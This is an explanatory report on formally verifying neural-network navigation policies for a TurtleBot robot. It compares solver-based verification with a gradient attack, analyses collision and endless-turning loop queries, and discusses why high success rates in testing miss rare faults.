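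### Comparison with a gradient attack

A gradient attack can look for violations with less computation than verification. It starts from one input and changes it step by step to raise the score of the unwanted action. Amir and colleagues used the Basic Iterative Method (BIM). At each step, BIM calculates whether a small increase in each input would raise or lower that score, then moves every input by a fixed amount in the direction that raises it. The team ran BIM on all 780 policies and all three collision queries, with the same slack margins as in verification. Each attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from the centre of the permitted input ranges. They left out the loop queries because they considered gradient attacks unsuitable for properties that span several time steps.

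| Algorithm | Queries | Violations found by verification | Violations found by BIM | Share found by BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 780 | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 780 | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 780 | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,340 | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

BIM missed 705 violations, a third of the total. They account for 77 per cent of the 919 attacks that found nothing. The second figure matters more to someone choosing a policy, because a policy seems safe when an attack finds nothing. Verification also found that DDQN had the most violations of the three training algorithms, whereas BIM alone makes it look almost as safe as PPO and much safer than Reinforce.

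### Whether one starting point was a fair test

Amir and colleagues started the attack at the centre of the input ranges, as a heuristic. For the forward query, the centre is 0.6 for the six clear beams and the target distance, 0.16 for the blocked beam and 0.5 for the target angle. With 40 steps of 0.01, an input can move by at most 0.4. A clear beam can therefore just reach either end of its range if every step goes in the same direction. The target angle can only reach values between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves out a fifth of its range. If the scale starts at the robot's heading, the attack never covered targets within 36 degrees of straight ahead, where a policy has the most reason to move forward.

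Using a single starting point has a more general weakness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM, succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of a violating input, the region from which following the gradient leads to that input. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack from random starting points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from this, so the remedy was well known by 2022. On a network as small as the TurtleBot's, a thousand restarts would have taken very little computing time.

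The slack margin may have widened the gap further. If an attack on a PPO policy reached an input where "forward" led by 4 points, it had found a real driving mistake but was counted as a failure. Without the margin, verification could have found at most 214 more violations, and BIM up to 919 more. The one-third shortfall therefore applies to this attack with these settings, and a better attack would probably have missed fewer violations.

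However, more restarts don't always help. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make a network misread a handwritten eight, but a complete solver found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a two. The network had been trained to resist such changes, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD does worse on networks trained this way. The TurtleBot policies had no such training, so they may be easier to attack.

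Later comparisons have had mixed results. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, again found verification better than gradient-based methods, this time for choosing networks that will cope with unfamiliar inputs. Their tasks included balancing a pole and controlling internet traffic. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares how well four attacks, including BIM and PGD, and three verifiers find violations. The verifier nnenum was faster than PGD in most cases, but the researchers could not conclude that either type of tool was more effective overall. Neither study repeats the TurtleBot comparison with a stronger attack.

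*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of queries for testing verifiers. Every query has a planted counterexample, and some of these are designed to be hard for PGD to find. A verifier that answers UNSAT on any of the queries therefore probably has a bug. On ordinary queries, such a bug could go unnoticed if no attack finds the counterexample that exposes it.

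Some newer tools combine the two approaches. ACT, which came tenth in the 2026 competition, uses several methods to search for counterexamples and also computes bounds for a proof, according to Ladner and colleagues. An attack can settle the easy SAT cases quickly and leave the rest to the verifier. Only the verifier can settle the UNSAT cases, however many times the attack is restarted, and accepting a policy requires UNSAT results. For the TurtleBot's collision queries, attacking first would save little time, since Marabou usually finished within seconds.

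## Checking whether the robot can turn on the spot for ever

If the TurtleBot turns on the spot among fixed obstacles and returns to an earlier heading, its policy must repeat the same turns for ever. A query about a few turns can therefore establish an endless loop. For example, a right turn followed by a left turn brings the robot back to its starting heading, so the solver only has to find a scene in which the policy makes those two turns.

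Amir and colleagues wrote queries for two kinds of in-place loop. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and left for ever. In a full cycle, it turns 30 degrees in the same direction twelve times, returning to its original heading, and then starts again.

### What the argument assumes

Strictly speaking, the robot's position and heading must recur, not just its nine inputs. A robot that also drives could receive the same nine numbers in two different places, respond in the same way and then see different surroundings. This can't happen to a robot that only turns, because its position is fixed and the target angle identifies its heading.

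The policy must be deterministic. If it draws its actions at random and completes one round of the loop with probability p, it completes n rounds with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows unless p is 1. At p = 0.9, the robot has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten rounds.

The policy must also have no memory. A policy that receives its last few observations together could turn right twice and left twice for ever. At the middle heading, it would repeat the turn it had just made. A query for such loops would have to require the whole stack of observations to recur, and cover more patterns. A recurrent network's internal values might approach a repeating pattern without ever repeating exactly, in which case no finite number of steps would close the loop.

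Finally, like the sliding window, the argument requires fixed surroundings and exact turns and readings. It also requires a target that does not move.

### The alternating loop

Let d₁ to d₈ be the distances to the nearest obstacles in eight neighbouring directions, from left to right. Let a be the target angle before the first turn, as a fraction of a full circle, and g the target distance. The query contains two copies of the network:

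| Copy | Lidar readings | Target angle | Target distance | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ to d₇ | a | g | Turn right |
| 2 | d₂ to d₈ | a + 1/12 | g | Turn left |

All eight obstacle distances and g must lie between 0.2 and 1, and both target angles must lie between 0 and 1. A third copy is unnecessary because it would have the same inputs as the first.

The query begins with a right turn, but it also covers robots that begin with a left turn. A robot that turns left and then right alternates between the same two headings, starting from the other one.

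A robot following a simple rule can get stuck in such a loop. Suppose it moves forward if the target is within 10 degrees of straight ahead and otherwise turns 30 degrees towards it. If the target is 15 degrees to the right, the robot turns right. The target is now 15 degrees to the left, so the robot turns back, and it never moves forward. To avoid this, the range of angles in which it moves forward must be at least as wide as one turn. A trained network's scores can produce the same behaviour for some combinations of readings, even though the network has no such explicit rule.

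### The full cycle

During a full cycle, the beams point in only twelve directions, so the scene consists of a ring of twelve distances, d₁ to d₁₂, numbered clockwise. At each heading, the robot sees seven neighbouring distances. Each right turn moves this window one place along the ring:

| Copy | Distances in the window, from left to right | Distance straight ahead | Target angle |
|---|---|---|---|
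| 1 | d₁ to d₇ | d₄ | a |
| 2 | d₂ to d₈ | d₅ | a + 1/12 |
| 3 | d₃ to d₉ | d₆ | a + 2/12 |
| 4 | d₄ to d₁₀ | d₇ | a + 3/12 |
| 5 | d₅ to d₁₁ | d₈ | a + 4/12 |
| 6 | d₆ to d₁₂ | d₉ | a + 5/12 |
| 7 | d₇ to d₁₂, d₁ | d₁₀ | a + 6/12 |
| 8 | d₈ to d₁₂, d₁ to d₂ | d₁₁ | a + 7/12 |
| 9 | d₉ to d₁₂, d₁ to d₃ | d₁₂ | a + 8/12 |
| 10 | d₁₀ to d₁₂, d₁ to d₄ | d₁ | a + 9/12 |
| 11 | d₁₁ to d₁₂, d₁ to d₅ | d₂ | a + 10/12 |
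| 12 | d₁₂, d₁ to d₆ | d₃ | a + 11/12 |

In every copy, "turn right" must have the highest score. After the twelfth turn, the window covers d₁ to d₇ again. For a left cycle, the robot turns left each time, which takes it through the table from bottom to top.

Twelve separate copies of the network would have 108 inputs, but in the ring only 14 are free: the twelve distances, one target angle and one target distance. Each copy has 32 ReLUs, so the query has 12 × 32 = 384 ReLUs.

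The ring must close for the same reason that a robot turning back must receive its old readings again. If each turn added a new reading, the query would have 7 + 11 = 18 free distances, and the last six would be in directions the robot had already measured. In the general method that Wu and colleagues describe, the first and last of k states are made equal. For a full cycle, the last state has to be the one after the twelfth turn, because the state in the twelfth copy comes after only eleven turns, when the robot is 30 degrees short of a full circle.

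A full cycle is a more striking fault than an alternating loop. At one of the twelve headings, the target is within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and to complete the cycle the policy must turn away from it even though every beam shows at least 20 cm of free space.

### Why these patterns cover every in-place loop

Every in-place loop in this model contains the alternating loop or one of the two full cycles. This follows from the robot's geometry and the assumptions above, not from experiments.

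At a given position, the robot has twelve possible headings. Each heading gives one observation and therefore one action. Now take any endless sequence of turns:

- **The robot changes its turning direction at some point.** Suppose it turns right at one heading and left at the next. The left turn takes it back to the first heading, where the policy turns right again, so the robot is in an alternating loop. A change from left to right leads to the same loop.
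- **The robot never changes direction.** It then passes through all twelve headings and turns the same way at each, which is a full cycle.

A longer pattern is impossible. To turn right twice and then left twice, for instance, the robot would have to turn right at the middle heading on one visit and left on the next. It may make a few turns before it starts alternating, but the query still finds the loop.

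If the solver rules out all three patterns, the robot can never make more than eleven turns before it moves forward. The search for in-place loops therefore never needs to go beyond twelve steps. Bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps, normally can't prove a property, because a violation might take more steps. For the Aurora network, Amir and colleagues therefore combined it with k-induction, which tries to prove that k bad states in a row are impossible from any starting state. They increased k until one of the two methods gave an answer.

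An engineer can also use the deduction to test a single scene quickly, by running the network once for each of the twelve headings. The robot can get stuck in that scene only if the policy turns right at one heading and left at the next heading clockwise, or if it makes the same turn at all twelve.

The result depends on the robot's limited set of movements. If the robot could also turn left by 60 degrees, it might turn right twice and then left once by 60 degrees. This three-step loop contains neither an alternating loop nor a full cycle. The size of the turn also affects how many copies of the network a full-cycle query needs. With turns of 50 degrees, the robot would need 36 turns to return to its original heading, so the query would need 36 copies.

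### What the printed limits leave out

The formulas in the TurtleBot paper's appendix are narrower than the general argument in three ways. Each limits what an UNSAT answer proves, but none makes a SAT answer less valid.

The printed formulas require the target angle to stay between 0 and 1 at every step and to change by exactly 1/12 per turn, but they don't let it wrap from 1 back to 0. This doesn't matter for a full cycle, because the robot passes through every heading. The query can therefore start at the heading where the angle is between 0 and 1/12, and the next eleven angles stay below 1. Starting there also helps the solver, because it restricts the target angle in each copy to a 30-degree range.

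An alternating loop has only two headings, and the point where the scale wraps round may lie between them. At any position, this is true of one of the twelve pairs of neighbouring headings, and the solver misses the loop between that pair. If the scale starts at the robot's heading, the missed pair is the one with the target between its two headings. This happens with the simple rule above, where the robot turns towards the target, overshoots and turns back. For example, a target 15 degrees to the right has an angle of 0.958, and after a right turn the angle should be 0.042. The formula gives 1.042, which is out of range, so the solver never considers this loop. If the scale starts directly behind the robot instead, the solver misses the loops with the target almost directly behind the robot.

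A policy might pass every printed loop query and still turn back and forth around the direction of the target. One more two-copy query, with the second angle set to a − 11/12, would check for this.

The appendix describes a full cycle as a fault if the robot has at least one escape direction. The printed limits are stricter. They require at least 20 cm of clearance in all twelve directions, so they also exclude loops close to an obstacle, which may be more likely.

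For example, suppose a thin post stands 15 cm in front of the robot and every other direction is clear. A policy that passes the collision queries must turn, say to the right. The post is now on the beam 30 degrees to the left, and the collision queries again require a turn. If the target is on the left, the policy may turn left and face the post again. The robot then alternates between right and left turns for ever without violating a collision query, and the loop query doesn't apply because one reading is below 20 cm. Allowing that reading to be between 13.5 and 18.5 cm, while the others stay at 20 cm or more, would cover this case with the same number of network copies.

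**The slack margin.** Amir and colleagues divided the slack margin by the number of steps in the query. The margin for each turn is therefore much smaller than in a collision query:

| Algorithm | Collision | Each turn of an alternating loop | Each turn of a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.0035 |
| Reinforce | 1.904 | 0.952 | 0.159 |
| PPO | 4.821 | 2.41 | 0.402 |

Lowering the margin makes sense because the original is larger than the lead in three quarters of ordinary decisions, so requiring it at all twelve turns would exclude nearly every full cycle. With a smaller margin, an UNSAT answer also rules out more loops. Even at 0.0035, the margin is 35 times the output tolerance that the 2026 verification competition allowed for counterexamples. However, dividing the margin gives collisions, alternating loops and full cycles different thresholds, so their counts aren't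 strictly comparable.

The smaller margin also matters if a policy samples its actions in operation. The following figures assume a PPO policy that turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax. In the weakest alternating loop that the query accepts, each turn has a probability of about 85 per cent, and the robot has about a 4 per cent chance of repeating the pattern ten times in a row. In the weakest full cycle, each turn has a probability of only 43 per cent, and the chance of completing even one circle is about 1 in 27,000. The loops that the solver returns may be stronger than this, but a SAT answer for a full cycle shows an endless loop only for a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action.

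### Query size and running time

The three kinds of query differ greatly in size, and in the time Amir and colleagues needed to solve them in 2022:

| Query | Network copies | Free inputs | ReLUs | Usual running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 9 | 32 | Seconds |
| Alternating loop | 2 | 10 | 64 | Minutes |
| Full cycle, left or right | 12 | 14 | 384 | Hours |

Each query had a 12-hour time limit. A query that reaches the limit does not show whether the policy can loop.

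The number of free inputs grows only from 9 to 14, so most of the extra work comes from the ReLUs. In the worst case, 384 unsettled ReLUs produce about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ combinations, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁹ for the 64 ReLUs of an alternating loop. The solver examines only a fraction of these combinations.

Wu and colleagues timed Marabou 2.0 on alternating loops in policies trained with Reinforce, giving it one processor core and an hour per query. For each of five policies saved during one training run, it took 365 to 816 seconds to prove that no loop exists. An early version of Marabou had failed to settle any of the five within an hour. SAT answers often took less than a second, because the solver can stop at the first loop it finds, but it must rule out every branch to prove that there is none. If full cycles follow the same pattern, the queries that ran out of time are more likely to be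 UNSAT than the ones that finished. This is only an inference from the smaller queries, and a rare loop can also take a long time to find.

### Making full-cycle queries easier

A full-cycle query uses twelve copies of the network, one for each step. The query fixes the sequence of turns in advance, so the copies share their inputs and none passes its output to the next. An engineer can therefore write the whole query as one ordinary network with 14 inputs, two hidden layers of 192 neurons each and 36 outputs. The differences in target angle go into the constants of the first layer, and the slack margin goes into those of the last. The unwanted behaviour is then expressed as 24 inequalities, two for each turn.

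This construction avoids the old competition format's limit of one network application per property. In principle, the tools of all eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* could therefore run the query. The construction also allows a gradient attack, because the combined scores change smoothly enough with the 14 inputs to guide it. Wu and colleagues write that Marabou can find loops where gradient-based approaches find none, but the TurtleBot study compared Marabou with a gradient attack only on collisions. Attacking the combined network from many random starting scenes would take little compute and could be tried before a verification run of several hours.

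Splitting the query into regions that several processor cores can search independently can also save time. Halving the range of each input gives 16,384 regions for the 14 inputs of a full cycle and 1,024 for the ten inputs of an alternating loop. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou's parallel mode splits the input ranges by default only if a query has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on the ReLUs. If Marabou counts shared inputs once, an alternating loop just meets this limit and a full cycle exceeds it. Users can override the default, and it would be worth testing both settings for full cycles.

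The solver may not need all twelve copies either. A right cycle requires the policy to turn right at every heading, so the cycle is impossible if there is even one heading at which the policy never turns right. In the second copy, for example, the target is between 30 and 60 degrees to the left if the scale starts at the robot's heading. A one-copy query can check whether the policy ever turns right in that range when every reading is at least 20 cm. If the solver returns UNSAT, which will probably take only seconds, no right cycle exists.

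There are twelve such queries, one for each copy. If all return SAT, the engineer can try two neighbouring copies, then three, and so on. This resembles the k-induction that Amir and colleagues used for Aurora, where excluding every bad sequence of length k also excludes all longer ones. The limits on the target angle matter because, without them, even a sensible policy may turn right six times in a row to face a target behind it, so queries on shorter sequences would usually return SAT and be inconclusive. An UNSAT answer for a few copies proves the same for all twelve, provided that each turn has the same slack margin as in the full query.

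### Would newer verifiers settle the unresolved queries?

The most direct evidence from 2025 concerns only collisions. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran a proof-producing version of Marabou on 2,340 queries from the TurtleBot study. It solved all of them, in 0.55 seconds on average. The 2,126 SAT and 214 UNSAT answers match the totals for the three collision queries, so the set apparently contains no loop queries.

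A closer comparison in size comes from the 300-ReLU aircraft collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu. In the PICID study, Isac and colleagues ran 180 queries on these networks with a limit of 90 minutes each:

| Verifier | Queries settled, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Marabou, producing proofs | 127 |
| PICID, one worker | 137 |
| PICID, parallel on 16 cores | 155 |
| NeuralSAT | 180 |

When PICID finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, it identifies which of those states caused the conflict and excludes every other branch that contains all of those states. This could help with full cycles, since a conflict between two neighbouring headings would otherwise recur in many branches. NeuralSAT also learns from conflicts, and it adds fast approximate bounds, which PICID omits because they are hard to prove in detail.

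NeuralSAT settled all 53 queries that Marabou left open, which suggests that newer tools would also settle at least some of the unresolved full cycles. But the comparison is inexact. Marabou also had to produce proofs, so the table understates what its ordinary version can do. ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers and five inputs, while the combined full-cycle network has two hidden layers and 14 inputs. Bounds usually loosen with every layer, so having fewer layers should make the full cycle easier to verify, but the additional inputs make its input space harder to divide into small regions.

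Producing independently checkable proofs would be more demanding. For the one-copy collision queries, the average UNSAT proof in *Proof Minimization* contained about 25,500 deductions, and removing unnecessary ones reduced this to about 8,000. On ACAS Xu, the average was about 302,000 before the reduction, and the solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries. When Isac and colleagues discarded unnecessary deductions during the search, memory failures fell to between 0 and 20, depending on the method, and UNSAT results rose from 82 to as many as 107. A full-cycle query has more ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network, so the solver could also run out of memory while producing its proof.

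Neither study reran the full-cycle queries. The trained policies and original code are public in a 1.8 GB archive, *Artifact for Paper* (2022), so a direct test would require no new training.

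## What verification found in policies with similar success rates

Amir and colleagues ran the three collision queries and the three loop queries on 780 trained policies, all of which had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of their training runs. They found at least one violation in all but two policies.

The team trained policies from 52 random seeds with each of the three algorithms. A seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices during training, so two seeds give different policies even with identical settings. From each seed they kept a family of five policies, which differ only in how many training episodes they received. This gave 260 policies per algorithm, or 780 in total. With six queries per policy, there were 4,680 queries.

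### Violations by algorithm

| Query | DDQN: SAT | DDQN: UNSAT | Reinforce: SAT | Reinforce: UNSAT | PPO: SAT | PPO: UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 259 | 1 | 255 | 5 | 196 | 64 |
| Forward collision | 248 | 12 | 254 | 6 | 197 | 63 |
| Right collision | 258 | 2 | 252 | 8 | 207 | 53 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 0 | 145 | 115 | 214 | 45 |
| Left cycle | 56 | 77 | 5 | 185 | 26 | 198 |
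| Right cycle | 56 | 61 | 120 | 97 | 30 | 198 |

Where a pair of numbers adds up to less than 260, the solver left the remaining queries unanswered. It left 452 unanswered in total. All but one were full-cycle queries, and nearly all ran into the 12-hour limit.

Verification found that 752 policies violated at least one collision property: all 260 trained with DDQN, 256 trained with Reinforce and 236 trained with PPO. Of the other 28 policies, 26 violated a loop property. In total, 778 policies (99.7 per cent) violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were trained with PPO.

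PPO policies' results on the three collision queries are strongly correlated. Between 20 and 25 per cent of the policies passed each query, so about three would have passed all of them if the results were independent, but 24 did. A PPO policy that turns away from an obstacle on one beam evidently tends to do so on the neighbouring beams too. But passing the collision queries gave no visible protection against loops, since 22 of those 24 policies failed a loop query.

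Collision and loop queries penalise opposite behaviours, which helps explain this result. A policy that always moved forward would fail every collision query but pass every loop query, while one that always turned right would pass every collision query but fail the right-cycle query. To pass all six queries, a policy has to turn when an obstacle is close and still move forward often enough to avoid turning in place forever.

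Amir and colleagues ran every query on every policy because they also wanted to compare the training algorithms. An engineer who needs only one usable policy could run the collision queries first. These take seconds and would have removed all but 28 candidates, leaving at most 56 full-cycle queries to run instead of 1,560.

### What the full-cycle percentages measure

The paper reports that 44.8 per cent of DDQN policies, 30.7 per cent of Reinforce policies and 12.4 per cent of PPO policies entered full cycles. These figures are really shares of queries. The team pooled left and right cycles, dropped the queries without an answer, and divided the SAT answers by what remained. The pooled counts allow other readings:

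| Full-cycle queries, both directions | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 112 | 125 | 56 |
| UNSAT | 138 | 282 | 396 |
| No answer | 270 | 113 | 68 |
| SAT as a share of answered queries | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| SAT share if every unanswered query were UNSAT | 21.5% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
| SAT share if every unanswered query were SAT | 73.5% | 45.8% | 23.8% |
| Policies with a known full cycle | 56 to 112 | 120 to 125 | 30 to 56 |

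More than half of the DDQN queries have no answer, so the true share of DDQN queries with violations could be anywhere from 21.5 to 73.5 per cent. Running times on the smaller loop queries suggest that the unanswered queries are mostly UNSAT. If so, the share is towards the lower end of that range, and DDQN may be no worse than Reinforce. PPO has fewer violations than Reinforce even if all 68 of its unanswered queries are violations, because its total would then be 124 and Reinforce already has 125.

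Counting policies instead of SAT answers changes the ranking of the algorithms. A policy can violate the left-cycle property, the right-cycle property or both, so the 112 SAT answers for DDQN come from between 56 and 112 policies, which is 22 to 43 per cent of the 260. For Reinforce the range is 46 to 48 per cent. On the answers available, Reinforce has the most policies with a known full cycle, although its reported percentage is well below DDQN's. Nearly all its violations go in one direction, so a typical violating policy adds one SAT answer and one UNSAT answer. The per-policy results released with the code should give exact numbers.

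### Right turns and alternating loops

Of the 125 full cycles found in Reinforce policies, 120 (96 per cent) were right cycles. DDQN policies had 56 cycles in each direction, and PPO policies had 26 in one direction and 30 in the other.

When the target is behind the robot, turning left and turning right are about equally good, so training does little to correct a policy that has drifted towards one of them. If chance alone set the direction, about half the seeds should go each way. Each seed has only five policies, so the 120 right cycles must come from at least 24 seeds, and chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result across that many. Something in the training set-up must therefore favour right turns under Reinforce. Amir and colleagues report the bias without identifying a cause. The arena alone is unlikely to be the cause if all three algorithms trained in the same one. Retraining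 with mirrored arenas, or with the two turning actions swapped in the output layer, would narrow down the possible causes.

Alternating loops are much more common than full cycles. Of the 780 policies, 619 have an alternating loop, including every DDQN policy. This is expected because an alternating loop requires only two particular decisions, while a full cycle requires twelve.

PPO does worse on alternating loops than its collision results would suggest. It produced 214 policies with an alternating loop (82.3 per cent), against 145 for Reinforce (55.8 per cent). The five policies from each seed resemble each other, so the 260 policies per algorithm provide less evidence than 260 independent ones would. But even if all five always agreed, leaving only 52 independent cases per algorithm, the gap would still be about three standard errors. The team set the slack margins separately for each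 algorithm, which could confound the comparison.

One plausible explanation is that PPO policies are more cautious. A policy that turns away from obstacles more readily will move forward at fewer headings, which leaves more pairs of headings it can get stuck between. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. If it is right, the PPO policies with the fewest collision violations should have the most loops.

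PPO had the fewest violations on four of the six properties, but Reinforce had fewer alternating loops and left cycles than PPO. Amir and colleagues add that the result does not necessarily mean that PPO policies perform better, only that they cope better with unusual situations.

### Violations that appear with more training

Because each family contains the same policy at five stages of training, the team could check whether longer training removes faults. For the two full-cycle properties, they called a family unstable if a property held for one policy but failed for a later one from the same seed. In those cases, the policy had in effect unlearned useful behavior even though its success rate stayed high.

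The counts were 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. The paper defines them as numbers of families, which would make DDQN's count 21 out of 52. It also describes them as alternations over two properties, so the total could instead be 104 combinations of family and turning direction, but the ranking is the same either way.

DDQN's alternation count is probably too low, because an alternation shows up only if the solver answers the queries on both the earlier and the later policy, and more than half of DDQN's full-cycle queries have no answer. PPO has half as many SAT answers as DDQN but one twenty-first as many alternations, so its smaller number of full cycles doesn't fully explain its low count. PPO's 56 violations must be spread over at least 12 combinations of seed and direction. The solver proved the property for a policy and then found a violation after further training in only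 one of these combinations. Most of PPO's full cycles seem to be present from the earliest saved policy.

Amir and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy. That fits the results but can't fully explain them, because Reinforce has no such limit and still had half as many alternations as DDQN.

A count of properties gained and lost can also miss changes in which inputs lead to unsafe behavior. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* examined PPO agents on a simple grid task called Jumping World, using several checkpoints 20 episodes apart late in training. The agents performed about equally well at each checkpoint, but the unsafe inputs shifted to different parts of the grid. A query over the whole grid would have returned SAT every time and missed this shift.

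A verification result applies only to the saved policy that was checked, so further training invalidates it. The most-trained policy in a family is not necessarily the best one to deploy.

### Choosing between the two survivors

Policies that pass every query can still behave differently. Amir and colleagues found that some safe policies took short routes close to obstacles, while others made long detours or stayed so far from obstacles that they never reached the target. These differences occurred even between policies trained with the same algorithm, and the team defined a bravery score to measure them.

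The bravery score is the inverse of the shortest distance at which the policy can choose to move forward when an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot has room to move. A binary search between 0.18 and 1 m finds this distance using one-step queries. If a query returns SAT, the policy can choose to move forward at that distance, so the next query tests a shorter one. If it returns UNSAT, the next query tests a longer one. Each query halves the range, so about seven locate the shortest distance to within 1 cm. Almost all searches finished within minutes.

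The two remaining policies need about 0.42 m and 0.88 m of free space ahead before they will move forward. If the target is 0.5 m ahead with a wall 0.2 m behind it, the front beam reads 0.7 m, so the second policy will not drive straight towards the target and would have to find another approach or fail. Amir and colleagues prefer the policy that needs less space, since both passed the safety queries and shorter routes use less energy.

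A SAT answer at 0.42 m means that the braver policy moves forward in at least one situation with an obstacle that close, though it may turn away much earlier in others. The UNSAT answers below 0.88 m are stronger because they mean that the cautious policy never moves forward at those distances under the conditions of the query.

That makes it odd that the cautious policy passed the loop queries. Suppose obstacles surround the robot at a distance of 50 cm in all twelve directions. If the policy never moves forward with an obstacle closer than 88 cm ahead, the robot can only turn, so it must end up in an alternating loop or a full cycle. The loop queries cover this scene, because every reading is above 20 cm. There are several possible explanations. The bravery queries may have required clear readings on the other beams, or the turns the policy chooses in this scene may outscore the other actions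 by less than the slack margin. One of the policy's full-cycle queries may also have timed out, since the two survivors are the policies for which no query returned SAT. Running the network once for each of the twelve headings would show what the robot does, and would be a sensible check before deploying this policy.

### Trials on a physical robot

Amir and colleagues also ran policies with violations on a real TurtleBot. They say that an extensive evaluation confirmed the collisions and loops the solver had found, and they published a short video of some of the trials. The trials rule out the possibility that the faults exist only in the idealised equations, because a real robot with noisy readings and imperfect turns also got stuck and hit things.

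The trials are also hard to use as evidence because the paper doesn't report the number of policies, counterexamples or runs, or the share of counterexamples that failed to reproduce. A video of successful demonstrations is compatible with very different shares. If 19 out of 20 loops had reproduced, one could trust the solver's loops almost as they stand, but if only 3 had, sensor noise would usually free the robot and the loop counts would considerably overstate the problem.

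In the paper's clearest example, a simulated robot keeps turning right and then left without end, although it could reach its target. When the team added an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left, the changed input broke the loop and the robot drove to the target. Marzari's February 2026 thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, opens with the same example to show how a policy that does well in tests can fail on a particular input. The robot failed in the scene with fewer obstacles, which a tester looking for difficult situations would probably not have tried.

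### Policies that never collided in testing

A policy with a 96 per cent success rate still fails in some trials, so better policies might pass verification. Two later studies examined policies that had not collided at all in testing.

Corsi and colleagues took the five best PPO policies for Particle World, a simulated navigation task. None of them collided in 100 test trials, yet verification found a violation of the safety requirement in all five.

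However, a hundred trials is a weak test. If a policy has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3 per cent. Elsewhere in the same study, policies from the same five seeds had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent when no additional safety component corrected their actions. If these are rates per trial, even the worst policy would complete 100 trials without a collision more than half the time. The five clean records are therefore partly due to the small number of trials, and a few thousand trials would have revealed some of the faults.

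The Jumping World experiment in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used longer tests. An agent moves over a grid towards a target, using four sensors to detect obstacles in the neighbouring cells. The safety properties require that it never step towards a detected obstacle, and the task is simple enough for them to cover every possible collision. The researchers ran 25 agents for 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per agent, and saw no collisions. Verification found inputs for each agent that led it to violate a safety property. When the agents started near those inputs, 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

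The tests hit no violating inputs in 120,000 actions, and sample size alone does not explain this. Violating inputs made up between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent of the region checked, so tests that sampled the region evenly would have hit at least 60. Even if only one action in ten took place next to an obstacle, they would have hit at least six. The unsafe inputs must therefore be mostly ones that the agents rarely encounter.

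The same agents reached the target in only 91 to 95 per cent of runs. Since they never collided, the remaining 5 to 9 per cent were all endless loops, which were not counted as safety violations. At least in this task, loops are common enough for ordinary testing to reveal them.

### Why the success rate misses these faults

Researchers had noticed the gap between the two kinds of measure before the TurtleBot study. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) compared a TurtleBot3 policy's success rate over the last 100 rounds of training with a "safe rate" computed from safety properties.

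A success rate is an average over the situations that a policy gets into. Suppose a fraction p of the policy's decisions in ordinary operation falls on violating inputs. The chance that n independent decisions include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each decision has a probability p = 0.00001 of exposing the fault, 10,000 decisions have about a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If p = 0, no amount of testing in the same environment will expose it. The result of a verification query doesn't depend on p, because one violating input is enough to make the property fail, even if the robot never meets that input.

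Rare failures barely affect the reward in training, because it is an average over visited situations, as the success rate is in testing. If a policy collides in one run out of 10,000, the collision penalty of 1 lowers its average reward by 0.0001. Shortening every run by one step raises it by 0.001, ten times as much. Maximising average reward will therefore favour a policy with the rare collision if its usual route is one step shorter.

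A policy gets little direct training on situations that rarely arise. All inputs share the same weights, so the network's output in a rare situation is largely a by-product of what it learned in other situations. This would explain why two policies with the same success rate can have completely different faults. In Jumping World, agents that differed only in their random starting weights had unsafe inputs in different parts of the grid, and the researchers conclude that one agent's faults can't be inferred from another's.

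Randomness during training can also hide loops. Reinforce and PPO policies draw their actions at random during training, and DDQN normally takes an occasional random action to explore. These random actions eventually break a loop, but the verification queries use the deterministic policy, which cannot escape this way. If the 96 per cent threshold applied to runs with random actions, as is usual for success rates recorded in training, many of the 619 policies with an alternating loop may never have been stuck for long before verification. Running each policy for a few hundred episodes without randomness before verification would have taken little computation and might have revealed some of the loops without a solver.

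Could a better reward function remove the faults? Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that it could not do so reliably. The obvious approach is to subtract a penalty for each kind of unwanted behaviour:

R(x) = r(x) + α₁j₁(x) + α₂j₂(x) + …

Here r is the reward for the main task, each j is a penalty for one kind of behaviour, and each α sets the weight of one penalty. The thesis cites experiments in which the policy did not follow a requirement when its penalty was too small, and performed the main task badly when the penalty was too large. In other experiments it cites, training became difficult with more than three requirements.

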